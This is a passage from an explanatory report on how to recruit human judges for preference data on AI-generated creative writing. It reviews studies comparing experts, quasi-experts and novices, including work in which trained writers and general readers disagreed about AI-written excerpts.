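Noise also lowers the correlation between two groups, because random errors in either average hide some of the match between them. A standard correction estimates what the correlation would be without this noise. If $r_{SE}$ is the observed correlation between students and experts, and $r_S$ and $r_E$ are the reliabilities of the two panels, the corrected correlation is

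$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{SE}}{\sqrt{r_S \, r_E}}$$

For the poems this gives .216 / √(.935 × .832) ≈ .245, and for the stories .709 / √(.925 × .924) ≈ .77. These figures estimate the correlation between the average ratings of an unlimited number of students and an unlimited number of experts. The poem correlation barely changes because averaging across 106 students and ten poets had already removed most of the noise, so nearly all of the disagreement came from the two groups applying different standards.

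Kaufman and colleagues object to using students as judges because the students agreed poorly with one another and because their average ratings did not match the poets'. Poor agreement matters little if researchers can recruit a hundred judges online, but the mismatch would remain however many took part.

Under the same assumptions, the formulas used earlier for panels of poets can also predict how often a panel of students would choose the text that the expert consensus favours.

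| Judges per pair | Match the poets' consensus on poems | Match the writers' consensus on stories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 student | 53% | 58% |
| 3 students | 54% | 63% |
| 10 students | 56% | 69% |
| 106 students | 58% | 76% |
| Unlimited students | 58% | 78% |
| 1 expert | 69% | 77% |

For poems, a single poet is a better guide to the poets' consensus than any number of students. For stories, 106 students are about as good a guide to the writers' consensus as one writer. If a developer wanted that consensus and hired ten students at a tenth of a writer's fee each, they would cost as much as one writer and be a worse guide.

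The 2013 reanalysis gives a partial check on these figures. The formulas predict that the average ratings of ten students should correlate about .54 with those of the ten writers. Across the 100 random panels, the correlation averaged .56 but ranged from .22 to .76, so a researcher who used only one panel could have wrongly concluded that students judge stories as badly as they judge poems.

Kaufman and colleagues say a correlation of .71 may be good enough for comparing groups, such as two classes taught in different ways, because errors in rating individual stories partly cancel out in a class average. For scoring individual works, they use the conventional minimum of about .90. Preference data is closer to scoring individual works, since each label compares two particular texts.

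A reward model trained on enough labels from students like these could predict other students' choices very well and still differ from professional writers' choices on about 22% of story pairs and 42% of poem pairs. Testing it on more student choices would not reveal the difference. Whether the difference is a failure depends on whose taste the developer wants to serve. Kaufman and colleagues compare novice ratings to the People's Choice Awards, which may predict a film's earnings better than critics do.

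With about 200 works in each study, the usual 95% interval runs from about .08 to .34 for the poem correlation and from .63 to .77 for the story correlation. A larger concern than sampling error is that each correlation comes from one set of works and one panel of experts, and that the works were ten-minute exercises by people not chosen for any interest in writing.

### Earlier comparisons between groups of judges

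Amabile had compared different groups of judges in the early 1980s, and the results were mostly between those two extremes.

| Works | Groups compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Collages by 22 girls aged 7 to 11 | Artists and psychologists | .44 |
| The same collages | Artists and art teachers | .65 |
| Children's artwork | Experts and a mixed group of non-experts | .69 |
| Cinquains (five-line poems) | Poets and well-educated non-poets | .80 |

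The artists and psychologists came from Stanford University, where the art teachers were taking a course. The psychologists lacked training in art but knew about children, so they were not complete novices. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that a correlation of .44 is too low for one group to replace the other. The psychologists' reliability was .73, and correcting for noise in both their ratings and the artists' would raise the correlation to between .55 and .60. With only 22 collages, though, the observed correlation is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from almost zero to about .7, so it can't show that the psychologists agreed with the artists less than the art teachers did.

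The .69 is also hard to interpret. According to Kaufman and Baer, the non-experts were a mix of psychology graduate students, schoolteachers and undergraduates, and Amabile reported only their combined results. Undergraduates alone might have matched the experts less well.

The cinquain result is the hardest to reconcile with the conclusion, drawn from the haiku study, that only poets can judge poetry. Both forms are very short, yet poets' and non-poets' ratings correlated at .80 for cinquains and .22 for haiku. Kaufman and Baer suggest that the poets may have had little more experience of cinquains than anyone else, because the form is a staple of elementary school classrooms that working poets rarely use. The non-poets in the cinquain study were five well-educated residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose background Amabile did not describe further.

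That explanation may be right, but the science-fiction haiku is hardly a central form of modern poetry either. The poets' general training could have helped them with the haiku but not with cinquains, or the Cambridge residents may have read more poetry than the California undergraduates. It is safest to treat .22 as a result for one form and one group of students, rather than for non-poets' judgement of poetry in general.

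Studies of other arts have also found groups of judges who agree among themselves but not with other groups. In Hickey's study of children's musical compositions, second-graders and seventh-graders agreed with each other about the pieces, and several kinds of music teacher agreed with one another and with music theorists. The children's ratings did not correlate with those of the teachers or the theorists. A researcher who had asked only the children would have found acceptable reliability and missed this disagreement.

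How much experts and novices differ can also depend on which attribute they are judging. In *Beauty in the Eye of Expert and Nonexpert Beholders* (Hekkert and Van Wieringen, 1996), professional art experts and non-experts with an active interest in art rated slides of work by young artists. Kaufman and colleagues report that the two groups' ratings were significantly correlated for originality but unrelated for craftsmanship and quality. Each set held only 10 to 20 slides, so a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for the usual preference question, which asks judges which text is better. That is a question about quality, and the groups agreed less on quality than on originality.

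A 2013 engineering comparison suggests the opposite. The average ratings of 274 psychology students correlated .79 with those of 15 professional engineers on how well mousetraps would work, but close to zero on how novel they were. However, with only five mousetraps, these correlations are too unstable to support a conclusion.

### Why the standards might differ

Kaufman and colleagues propose that students matched the story writers better because people read more fiction than poetry. Film research gives this some support, since Cseh and Jeffries report that the student raters who had seen the most films agreed best with critics. But familiarity with an art form is evidently not enough to make people judge it as critics do. Students watch plenty of films, yet Kaufman and Baer put the overall correlation between students and critics at only .43.

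The students' average ratings were closer to the experts' for stories than for poems, but the students agreed with each other slightly less about stories, with an estimated alpha of .53 for ten students compared with .58 for poems. Familiarity also fails to explain this lower agreement. If reading fiction had given the students a shared idea of what makes a story good, they should have agreed more about stories than about poems.

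A simpler explanation is that stories written in ten minutes differ in obvious ways. Some writers will have finished a plot and others will have stopped after a few sentences, whereas a haiku is always three lines long. If students and writers agreed mainly about completeness and effort, the correlation of .71 would overstate their agreement on stories by current language models, which nearly always finish their stories. Kaufman and colleagues likewise expect novices and experts to agree more when the work varies more in creativity. How far the correlation would fall for model stories is unknown.

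Kaufman and Baer hypothesize more broadly that novices should do worst in fields whose experts share a well-defined body of knowledge, such as physics, and better in the arts. This hypothesis doesn't explain the gap between poems and stories, since both would rank close together.

Other researchers consider the role of emotion. *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* cites work in which feelings influenced novices' appraisals of visual art more than experts', and other work in which people with some training understood complex pictures better and so found them more interesting. Chaudhuri, Dooley and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Poetic Creativity*, tested a version of this idea on poetry. They analysed ratings from 96 of the people they recruited online, 39 of whom had a degree in English literature. Each participant saw 36 poems for 30 seconds apiece and rated them from 1 to 7 on creativity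 and five other qualities, three of which best predicted the creativity ratings.

| Rise in creativity rating for each extra point of: | No English degree | English degree |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic appeal | .31 | .38 |
| Pleasantness of the emotion felt | .20 | .12 |
| Surprise | .25 | .19 |

The graduates gave more weight to aesthetic appeal and less to their own feelings and to surprise, as the researchers had predicted. All three differences were statistically significant but small. They disappeared when Chaudhuri and colleagues defined experts as the 21 people who had been involved with poetry for at least ten years. That group may be too small to reveal such small differences.

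Even if these weights are accurate, they can't explain the gap between students and poets. If the two groups saw the same amount of beauty, pleasantness and surprise in each poem and differed only in how they weighted them, their creativity scores would correlate at about .96 or higher, assuming the three qualities varied equally. For the correlation to be near .22, the groups would have to disagree about which poems are beautiful or surprising. Published poets may also differ from the public far more than English graduates do, and Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest that eminent poets or critics might have shown stronger effects.

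In *The Power of Brevity*, Chaudhuri and Bhattacharya (2025) asked 51 people to rate 70 haiku and 70 senryu, which have the same form as haiku but deal with human nature, often humorously. For both kinds of poem, originality predicted the creativity ratings better than aesthetic appeal, vivid imagery or emotion did. These readers thus seem to have understood creativity much as creativity researchers do, which would fit with experts and novices disagreeing over what is surprising.

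Readers can share that idea and still rank poems differently, because they judge a poem's originality by comparing it with others they have read. Someone who has read two science-fiction haiku may be struck by an image that a poet has seen dozens of times. This explanation probably fits the poem study best, although Hekkert and Van Wieringen found that experts and non-experts agreed about originality, which counts against it. No study described here has tested it directly, for example by having novices read several hundred haiku before rating any. If it is right, it is another reason to want judges who already know the stock images that AI models use.

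## Matching the judge to the kind of writing

Published writers are scarce and expensive, and undergraduates judge by a different standard, especially for poems. Quasi-experts, such as English teachers, graduate students and serious amateurs, are easier to recruit than experts, and their average ratings of short stories come close to those of professional writers. There is much less evidence for other kinds of writing, and a judge's credentials can be a poor predictor of how closely their ratings will match those of experts.

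### How much experience makes an expert

Kaufman and Baer cite research which found that people need about ten years in a field before they contribute anything substantial to it. Learning to judge work may well take less time than learning to make it, and CAT researchers have often asked for less experience from their judges. According to Cseh and Jeffries, Amabile's artists had at least four to five years of studio experience. Amabile required judges to know the field well, at least at the level of the works in the study. A later handbook adds that judges should have clearly more expertise than the people whose work they rate.

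Both rules are easy to apply to schoolchildren's poems. The handbook's rule is hard to apply to a language model, which has no career to compare with a judge's. Amabile's rule is easier to apply, because a developer can ask potential judges how much similar writing they have read.

Research on films suggests that expertise comes in degrees. Jonathan Plucker and colleagues compared ratings of 680 films by professional critics, users of film websites and college students. The website users probably included film buffs and people in the industry as well as ordinary viewers. Jarrett (2009), in *Do professional movie critics evaluate films the same way*, reports that the critics were the harshest and the students the most generous, with the website users in between. Kaufman and colleagues quote correlations that fit this order: .72 between critics and website users, .65 between website users and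 students, and .43 between critics and students.

If critics and students had nothing in common except what each shared with the website users, their correlation would be .72 × .65, or .47. The actual figure is close to that, so a single scale running from student to critic describes the results quite well. But the website users could have read the critics' reviews before voting, which would have raised the .72 correlation between those two groups.

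### Quasi-experts and short stories

The 2013 paper in which Kaufman and colleagues reanalysed the undergraduates' story ratings also reports two new studies of quasi-experts. For one of them, 41 quasi-experts rated the same ten-minute stories, with the same instructions as the professional writers. They belonged to four groups:

- Twelve advanced students of creativity research, nine of whom had presented their work at professional conferences.
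- Nine working English teachers with at least two years' experience.
- Ten undergraduates training to teach in elementary schools, who had some experience of grading children's papers.
- Ten undergraduates taking a double major in English and secondary education.

The table's last column shows how often each panel's average and the writers' consensus would favour the same story, estimated using the same conversion as before.

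| Quasi-experts | Correlation with writers | Correlation with undergraduates | Pairs matching the writers' consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity students | .91 | .73 | 90% |
| English teachers | .86 | .81 | 85% |
| Education majors | .80 | .81 | 81% |
| English majors | .77 | .77 | 80% |
| All 41 together | .89 | .83 | 88% |

The creativity students agreed with the professional writers almost as closely as a second panel of writers would have. The writers' own reliability implies that two panels of ten writers would correlate at about .92. Yet Kaufman and colleagues mention no training in fiction for the creativity students. The English majors had a more literary education, but their ratings were no closer to the writers' than to the ordinary undergraduates'.

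One possible explanation is familiarity. All 12 creativity students had helped to run creativity experiments, so they may have read many quick stories by undergraduates. They had also studied creativity, the quality everyone had to rate, and might have done less well if asked which story was better. Each group had only nine to 12 members, so the ranking of the four groups could change with different people. The small gap between the education and English majors means very little.

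Quasi-experts also agreed with each other far more than undergraduates did. The alpha for all 41 quasi-experts was .97, which implies a single-judge reliability of about .44, compared with .55 for the writers and .10 for the undergraduates. Combining these figures with the correlations gives the expected accuracy of small panels on the stories.

| Judges per pair | Writers | Quasi-experts | Undergraduates |
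|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 71% | 58% |
| 3 | 85% | 79% | 63% |
| 10 | 91% | 85% | 69% |

Two quasi-experts would match the writers' consensus on about 76% of pairs, almost as often as one writer. For stories like these, quasi-experts are therefore good value if each costs less than half as much as a writer. Their advantage shrinks as panels grow, because adding more quasi-experts doesn't remove the difference between their standards and the writers'. Even an unlimited number of them would match the consensus on only about 89% of pairs.

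### Mousetraps and codified knowledge

In the other study, professional engineers and psychology students rated five mousetraps. The engineers all had at least ten years' experience, and Kaufman and colleagues added 31 first-year engineering students as quasi-experts. The engineering students' ratings of overall creativity correlated .96 with the psychology students' ratings but only .52 with the professional engineers'. When the researchers drew random groups of ten psychology students, the groups' ratings still correlated .85 on average with the engineering students' ratings.

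The engineering students' ratings came closer to the engineers' on novelty (a correlation of .71) and on how well a trap would work (.78). The correlation was .02 for genesis, the researchers' term for whether a design opens up new perspectives.

Kaufman and colleagues attribute the contrast with the story study to how codified each field is. Engineering students learn an agreed body of knowledge on accredited degrees, and professional organizations then certify engineers at defined levels. A writer can learn from a course, a mentor or practice, and the standard for getting published varies widely. On this account, the differences between novices, quasi-experts and experts are sharper in engineering than in writing, so a quasi-expert in engineering is a worse substitute for an expert.

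The mousetrap study can't support much of this. With only five items, the usual 95% interval for the correlation of .52 runs from about −.67 to .96, which includes the .89 from the story study. The quasi-experts in the two studies also differed in experience, since some of the English teachers had taught for years while the engineering students were in the first year of their degree. The engineering students may have resembled the psychology students because both groups were mostly beginners.

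Codification also can't explain why undergraduates matched the experts much worse on poems than on stories, since neither form is codified. Nor can it explain why the gap varies within painting, since the field is equally codified for figurative and abstract work. Kaufman and Baer report that the experts and novices in Hekkert and Van Wieringen's study tended to agree about figurative art but differed widely in how much they liked abstract paintings, with quasi-experts in the middle.

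Familiarity with the kind of work fits these results better, since most people have seen fewer abstract paintings than figurative ones and read fewer poems than stories. If familiarity is the reason, undergraduates might agree with experts fairly well on a conventional story written by a model but poorly on an experimental one.

### Different kinds of expert

Someone who can afford experts still has to choose which kind to use. For poems by teenagers, the candidates include poets, editors, teachers and creativity researchers. In Baer and colleagues' study of writing by eighth-graders, the 13 judges included four published writers, four middle-school teachers who emphasised creative writing, and five psychologists who had published on creativity. Kaufman and Baer give the correlations between these groups' ratings for a subset of 27 stories and 28 poems.

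| Groups compared | Stories | Poems |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists and teachers | .90 | .69 |
| Psychologists and writers | .67 | .87 |
| Teachers and writers | .69 | .73 |

The psychologists agreed most with the teachers on stories but most with the writers on poems. *Rater-Domain Interactions in the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2009), by Baer, Kaufman and Riggs, concludes that both the amount and the kind of expertise judges need vary with the task. These correlations are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be true. The alpha for all 13 judges was .88 for both stories and poems. If the judges all shared one standard and differed only through noise, panels of four or five of them would correlate at about .70. The correlations in the table average .75 for stories and .76 for poems, so judges of different kinds agreed at least as well as we would expect if the 13 had been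 divided at random. The reversal between stories and poems is large enough to be interesting, but too uncertain to determine which kind of judge to hire.

A Taiwanese study of children's poems by Cheng and colleagues (2010) supports the same conclusion. The judges were three experienced teachers, three teachers who had won national writing awards, and three professors of children's literature. Kaufman and Baer report reliabilities of .62, .69 and .58 for the three groups and .85 for all nine judges together. By the Spearman–Brown formula, nine judges of a single kind would have reached about .84. Mixing the professors with the teachers therefore did not lower reliability, which suggests that they judged by much the same standard.

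In both studies, the judges' job titles seem to have mattered little. A developer could reasonably mix editors, teachers and writers on a panel for stories written by AI models, as long as they all know the form and the kind of work they are judging.

### Talented students

Kaufman, Gentile and Baer (2005), in *Do Gifted Student Writers and Creative Writing Experts Rate Creativity the Same Way?*, gave the same 27 stories and 28 poems to eight high-school students with no professional standing. The students attended the New Jersey Governor's School of the Arts, a summer programme whose creative writing course accepted 10% of applicants based on writing samples and interviews.

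The students' average ratings correlated .77 with the experts' for stories and .78 for poems. Correcting for noise in both panels raises these figures to about .95 and .92. The students' alphas were .74 for stories and .82 for poems, which is respectable for a panel of eight. The students agreed most closely with the published writers (.74 for stories and .80 for poems), which Kaufman, Gentile and Baer find unsurprising because the students hope to join that group.

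The result for poems contrasts with the .22 for the 106 undergraduates. Part of the difference probably comes from the poems, because the eighth-graders' best work varied widely, while the undergraduates were judging haiku written in ten minutes. Still, talented students did no worse at judging poems than stories, so experts and non-experts don't always disagree about short poems. People who write poems may need little further expertise to judge them as poets do.

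With only 28 poems, the true value behind the uncorrected .78 could easily be anywhere from .57 to .89. Kaufman, Gentile and Baer also caution against applying their results to ordinary student writers, and note that someone who recognises a good poem may not be able to explain what makes it good. Being unable to explain matters less for preference data, because the judge usually only has to choose. The study does suggest a cheap way to recruit judges, which is to use students from selective writing courses, where staff have already read their work.

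### When eminent judges are a bad fit

The most accomplished person in a field can be a poor judge of everyday work. In Hickey's study of 11 pieces of children's music, the composers effectively did not agree with one another, with a reliability of .04. Music teachers reached .64, music theorists .73, and even second-graders .50. The composers' ratings also had very weak or negative correlations with those of every other group.

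Only three composers rated the 11 pieces, and the usual 95% interval for their reliability extends up to about .7, so three other composers might have agreed quite well. Even so, the result fits a concern Kaufman and Baer raise about poetry. They note that Pulitzer Prize juries include past winners and poets laureate, but that a less famous expert who has experience with children would probably judge fourth-graders' poems better.

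Unfamiliarity with the kind of writing seems a more likely cause of disagreement than eminence. The ten published writers in the story study reached an alpha of .92 on stories that undergraduates wrote quickly, so professional standing alone does not stop judges from agreeing about everyday work. Studies conflict on whether highly creative people judge more harshly. Kaufman and Baer cite one in which more creative judges rated more restrictively, and another in which more original judges gave higher ratings to original work.

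Training a reward model requires judges who can tell which of two flat stories is better and who agree with each other. A celebrated novelist who finds every model story equally lifeless would be a bad source of preference data, even if that opinion is sound. An editor who reads hundreds of submissions a year from unknown writers has had far more practice at telling weak stories apart.

### Skill in one form and judgement in another

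Experts in one kind of writing may know little about another. Kaufman and Baer suggest that an expert in haiku may not be the best judge of sonnets, and that whether a scholar of Chaucer is qualified to judge modern poems depends on what else that scholar reads. The research behind this suggestion is more about how people write than how they judge writing.

Baer (1996), in *The Effects of Task-Specific Divergent-Thinking Training*, tested whether skill at poetry carries over to stories. Twice a week for four weeks, 79 seventh-graders practised finding rhymes, alliteration, metaphors and images, while 78 others had their ordinary lessons. Every student then wrote a poem and a story, which published writers rated from 1 to 5. The trained students' poems averaged 3.00 and the other students' poems 2.21, a gap of 0.80. For the stories, the gap was only 0.32 and fell just short of statistical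 significance. Baer and McKool report that correlations between people's creativity ratings in different fields are near zero.

If skill at writing poems and skill at writing stories are largely separate, skill at judging them may be too. None of these studies tested this directly by having poets and fiction writers each judge both forms. The creativity students, who matched the professional writers on stories, are a counterexample to a strict rule that only people who practise a form can judge it. Matching judges to the form is a sensible way to choose whom to approach, but whether they are good enough still has to be measured.

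### Recruiting judges for model writing

A developer can sort the project's prompts by form, such as poem, short story or screenplay, and then by genre, and recruit a separate pool of judges for each form. A prize for novels should not qualify anyone to judge poems, or the reverse. Baer's judges are a good example because they had all published in the form they judged and were used to reading middle-school students' work. The equivalent for AI writing is a judge who has practised the form and read plenty of AI writing in it.

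A small panel of perhaps ten experts in the form then rates a sample of the models' own writing. Candidates for the larger pool rate the same pieces without seeing the experts' ratings, and the developer correlates each candidate's ratings with the experts' average. Student stories would make this test too easy, for the same reason they would distort a pilot.

The story study gives a rough idea of how many pieces this takes. A typical quasi-expert's ratings should correlate about .60 with the average ratings of ten writers, and a typical undergraduate's about .23. With 55 stories, a cut-off of about .43 would reject one in 20 of the typical quasi-experts and accept one in 20 of the typical undergraduates. If the stories varied half as much in quality, the two correlations would fall to about .33 and .11, and the same accuracy would require about 200 stories. The result of a test with ten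 or 20 pieces would depend mostly on chance.

Some candidates will still pass by luck, so the developer should correlate the admitted pool's average ratings with the experts' on fresh pieces. After correction for noise, the correlation shows how much adding more quasi-experts could help. It was .94 for all 41 quasi-experts on stories, and at that level a very large pool would match the writers' consensus on 89% of pairs. At .80, it would match on 80%.

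A strict cut-off excludes people with considered but unusual taste along with careless ones. A lenient cut-off followed by more judgements per pair is probably better when the experts disagree.

After that, the experts can keep rating a random share of the quasi-experts' pairs to detect drift. Kaufman and Baer describe a similar division of labour at NASA, which let amateur astronomers mark craters on photographs of Mars. The average of the amateurs' coordinates closely matched the scientists' findings. But stories have no equivalent of a crater's correct location, so the experts' ratings have to serve as the standard.

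Sawicki and colleagues used a cheaper standard for their 90 poems, the venue where each had appeared. The two model judges, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, matched this standard better than non-expert people did, particularly when the models judged small batches. A developer could screen human or model judges this way without hiring experts, but would learn only how well they rank poems with a publication history, which a model's new poems lack.

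This procedure assumes that the developer wants to reproduce expert judgement. *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (2024) added non-experts to a CAT-based procedure because both experts and non-experts read AI-generated text. Agreement with experts would be the wrong criterion for choosing a judge meant to reflect that wider audience.

### Kinds of writing without evidence

Baer and McKool list poems, collages and short stories as the most common CAT tasks, and comparisons between groups of judges cover an equally narrow range. For writing, they cover short stories by undergraduates and eighth-graders, two kinds of very short poem, and poems by schoolchildren. One expert panel rated personal narratives with good reliability, but no figures show whether quasi-experts would match that reliability.

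None of the studies described here compared experts with quasi-experts on novels, screenplays, stage plays, song lyrics, comedy, essays or interactive role-play. None compared judges who specialise in a genre, such as romance, fantasy or crime, with judges who don't. One of the two titles in the story study, "2305", invites science fiction, but Kaufman and colleagues describe the writers' degrees and publications without saying which genres they wrote in. The case for recruiting judges by genre is therefore extrapolated from the evidence about forms, which is mostly indirect.

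For some kinds of writing, it isn't clear who the experts are. Kaufman and Baer give the example of car commercials, where advertisers, filmmakers, manufacturers and buyers all have some claim to expertise. They report that psychology graduate students agreed well about the creativity of photo captions, a form with no obvious experts, but are less sure that ratings of such work are valid. Role-play with a chatbot is similar, since frequent players may know more about what works than any published author.

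In these cases, the developer can recruit two plausible pools of judges, such as screenwriters and regular players for role-play, and have both rate the same pieces. If the pools' average ratings agree after correction for noise, either pool will do. If they disagree, the developer should keep the two sets of labels separate, because a reward model trained on the mixture would learn a compromise that matches neither pool's judgments.

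## Expert and general readers of model writing, and whose judgement to collect

When undergraduates and professional writers rated the same ten-minute stories, their averages matched fairly well. Expert and general readers have disagreed more sharply about AI writing. In two studies in which both groups read the same texts, the trained readers preferred the human writing and the general readers preferred the AI writing. A reward model could therefore learn opposite preferences depending on which group's ratings it is trained on, so a developer has to decide whose judgement to collect.

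### Trained writers and general readers judge the same excerpts

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran the larger of these comparisons. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate creative writing (MFA) programmes, to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Junot Díaz. For each author, the writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of the passage to be written. They wrote up to 450 words, with no time limit, for $75. Three writers imitated each author, which gave 150 human excerpts.

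The researchers produced AI excerpts in two ways. In the first, they prompted GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with the same instructions the writers received, and paired each human excerpt with one from a model. In the second, they fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, which they paired with all three human versions, making 90 pairs.

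The 28 writers also served as the expert readers, but never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates in the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Three experts and 19 or 21 general readers judged each pair without being told which text came from a model. For quality, they chose the better-written excerpt. For style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt that was closer to it. The readers made 10,920 judgements, half on quality and half on style. The table gives the share of judgements that favoured the AI excerpt.

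| Comparison with human excerpts | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, GPT-4o with prompting | 19% | 62% |
| Quality, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prompting | 43% | 60% |
| Quality, Gemini 1.5 Pro with prompting | 19% | 50% |
| Quality, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 58% | 70% |
| Style, average of the three prompted models | 29% | 51% |
| Style, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 74% | 80% |

Experts chose the AI excerpt for quality 27% of the time and general readers 57%, averaged over the three prompted models. Fine-tuning made both groups choose the AI text more often and narrowed the gap between them from 30 percentage points to 12.

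All the models date from 2024, so these win rates are a poor guide to current AI writing. The gap between the groups is more likely to last than the rates, but it could also have changed. The expert readers came from the same small group as the human writers and had all attempted the same kind of imitation, so they may have favoured excerpts that handled the task as they would have. Independent editors could have chosen differently. The researchers also helped the fine-tuned models by replacing outputs that left out required content and using GPT-4o to correct grammar and inconsistencies. The human writers were good, but they may not have been skilled at imitation.

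### Reading the odds ratios

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios, where values below 1 favour the human text and values above 1 favour the model's. When the models were prompted, the odds ratio for quality was 0.13 among experts and 1.82 among general readers. After fine-tuning, it was 1.87 among experts and 5.42 among general readers.

Each judgement enters the analysis twice, once for each excerpt. If the AI excerpt wins a share $p$ of the judgements, the human excerpt wins $1-p$, and the ratio compares the odds of the two:

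$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

For style after fine-tuning, experts chose the AI excerpt 74% of the time, which is odds of about 2.86 to 1. The published ratio of 8.16 is roughly the square of those odds. A reader who took 8.16 as ordinary odds would wrongly conclude that the AI excerpt won 89% of the time. Similarly, under prompting, experts chose the human excerpt for quality about 2.7 times as often as the AI one, but the researchers describe the experts' ratios as six- to eight-fold preferences for human text.

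### A clear preference with little agreement

For quality under prompting, kappa was .41 among experts and .08 among general readers. These values imply that two experts would choose the same excerpt on about 77% of pairs, and two general readers on about 55%. Given each group's overall preference, chance agreement would be 60% for experts and 51% for general readers.

General readers preferred the AI excerpts overall, choosing them in 57% of their 2,850 quality judgements in this condition. Random choices would almost certainly have given a share between 48% and 52%. Kappa can be close to zero despite such a preference, because it counts a group's overall preference for one side as chance agreement. These readers agreed very little about which pairs were exceptions to their general preference.

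The earlier conversion from agreement on choices to single-judge reliability gives about .16 for a general reader and .74 for an expert. It would therefore take about 16 general readers to reproduce their group's consensus as reliably as one expert reproduces the experts'. Experts earned $7.50 per quality comparison. General readers earned about $15 an hour, so 16 of them would cost $20 if a comparison takes five minutes. This makes general readers an expensive source of reliable labels for individual pairs, even for a developer who wants labels that reflect only their taste. The expense matters most for test sets, where each label should be right.

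The experts' high reliability probably won't carry over to ordinary preference data. Every pair they judged contained a human text and an AI text, and the prompted models had recognisable habits that the human writers lacked. Two responses from one model share those habits, so experts couldn't use them to choose between the responses and would probably agree less.

After fine-tuning, the experts' kappa for quality rose to .67, which implies that all three chose the same excerpt on about three-quarters of the pairs. If each had independently picked the AI text with a probability of 58%, they would have been unanimous on only about a quarter. The experts therefore usually agreed about a pair, favouring the AI excerpt on some pairs and the human one on others, rather than being almost evenly split on each of the 90 pairs.

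The 58% is less certain than its published interval of 52% to 64% suggests, because the interval accounts for differences between readers but not between excerpts, and the 90 pairs contain only 30 AI excerpts. With a new set of excerpts from the same fine-tuned models, the experts might have shown no overall preference.

### The reasons that readers gave

Every reader had to explain each choice in a few sentences. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed these explanations from the same 28 experts and a smaller group of general readers (131). Their headline figures look different from those above: experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of prompted pairs and AI writing in 62.2% of fine-tuned pairs.

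These figures count pairs by majority vote, whereas the 73% and 58% in the larger study count individual judgements. Majority voting counts a two-to-one vote as a full win, which usually makes a group's preference look stronger. Experts favoured the human text in 327 of their 450 quality judgements on the 150 prompted pairs (73%), which gave it a majority in 124 pairs (82.7%).

The two papers also disagree about whether fine-tuning closed the gap between the groups. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found a difference of 6.7 points afterwards, which was not statistically significant. But they had five general readers per pair and compared only 90 majority votes. The larger study had 21 general readers per pair and found a significant difference. Its estimate deserves more weight because of its larger sample.

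General readers mostly explained their choices by praising writing that flowed well, was organised and was easy to follow. They often called a passage moving or beautiful without saying what made it so. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, though Wallace is famous for very long sentences. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words to the general readers' 79, and quoted particular lines more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and the rhythm, and they criticised repetition and over-explanation. Different experts often picked out the same line or the same fault. Some of these differences may be because the experts were paid more per comparison and had all taught writing.

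One passage, an imitation of Tony Tulathimutte, shows both standards. It describes a man who comes out as gay in an email to everyone he knows and gets mild, friendly replies. All three experts preferred the human excerpt to GPT-4o's prompted version, and two complained about a simile involving spaghetti. All three preferred the fine-tuned version to the same human excerpt, and one praised its internet slang and idiosyncratic voice. A general reader who saw that second pair chose the human excerpt because the AI version was hard to follow and needed rereading, so general readers don't always favour the AI text.

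Pangram, an AI-detection program, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI writing but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the prompting condition, experts were much less likely to choose excerpts that Pangram scored as machine-like, while general readers did not penalise them. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that clichés accounted for only about 16% of this effect among experts.

The experts may have disliked these excerpts for their faults, or they may have marked them down because they recognised a machine's writing. In an interview after the study, one writer admitted that "you want to always be picking the person". The experts' explanations point to real faults in the text, but a reader who suspects a machine can easily find faults to cite. The problem is smaller in preference data that compares two AI texts, because recognising AI writing then gives no reason to favour either one.

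Experts don't always apply the standards they believe in. Another writer admitted to looking mainly for readability, and worried that they had chosen the easier text over the more unusual one. Comparing short passages quickly may encourage any reader to favour the easier text.

### Sixty people and sixty models

In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas found an even sharper reversal with much simpler texts. They asked 60 people and 60 AI models to write stories of up to five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Each wrote four stories, with different words for each story. After the researchers removed unsuitable entries, 431 stories remained.

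Two psychology graduate students with experience of creative writing rated all the stories. They are closer to quasi-experts, though Ismayilzada and colleagues call them experts. A separate group of 96 general readers rated 273 of the stories, with five ratings for each, and three model judges rated the full set. The creativity ratings, on a five-point scale, were as follows.

| Judges | Human stories | AI stories |
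|---|---|---|
| Quasi-experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| General readers | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Model judges | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The human writers were ordinary members of the public, so admiration for professional skill can't explain why the quasi-experts preferred their stories. The model judges had the same preference as the general readers, but more strongly. A developer who used them as a cheap substitute for trained readers would have reversed the labels on many pairs.

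The researchers then tested which measurable features predicted the ratings. Quasi-experts gave higher ratings to stories whose content differed from the other stories written around the same words. General readers and model judges gave those stories lower ratings, and higher ratings to stories that used a larger number of distinct words. The AI stories were longer and more alike than the human stories. The phrase "in the heart of the" occurred 33 times in the AI stories, while no five-word phrase occurred more than twice in the human stories.

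The analysis doesn't quite show that general readers reward length and dislike originality, because it pooled human and AI stories without controlling for who wrote them. If general readers liked the AI stories for some other reason, such as correct grammar, then anything typical of AI stories would have predicted high ratings, including their length and their similarity to each other.

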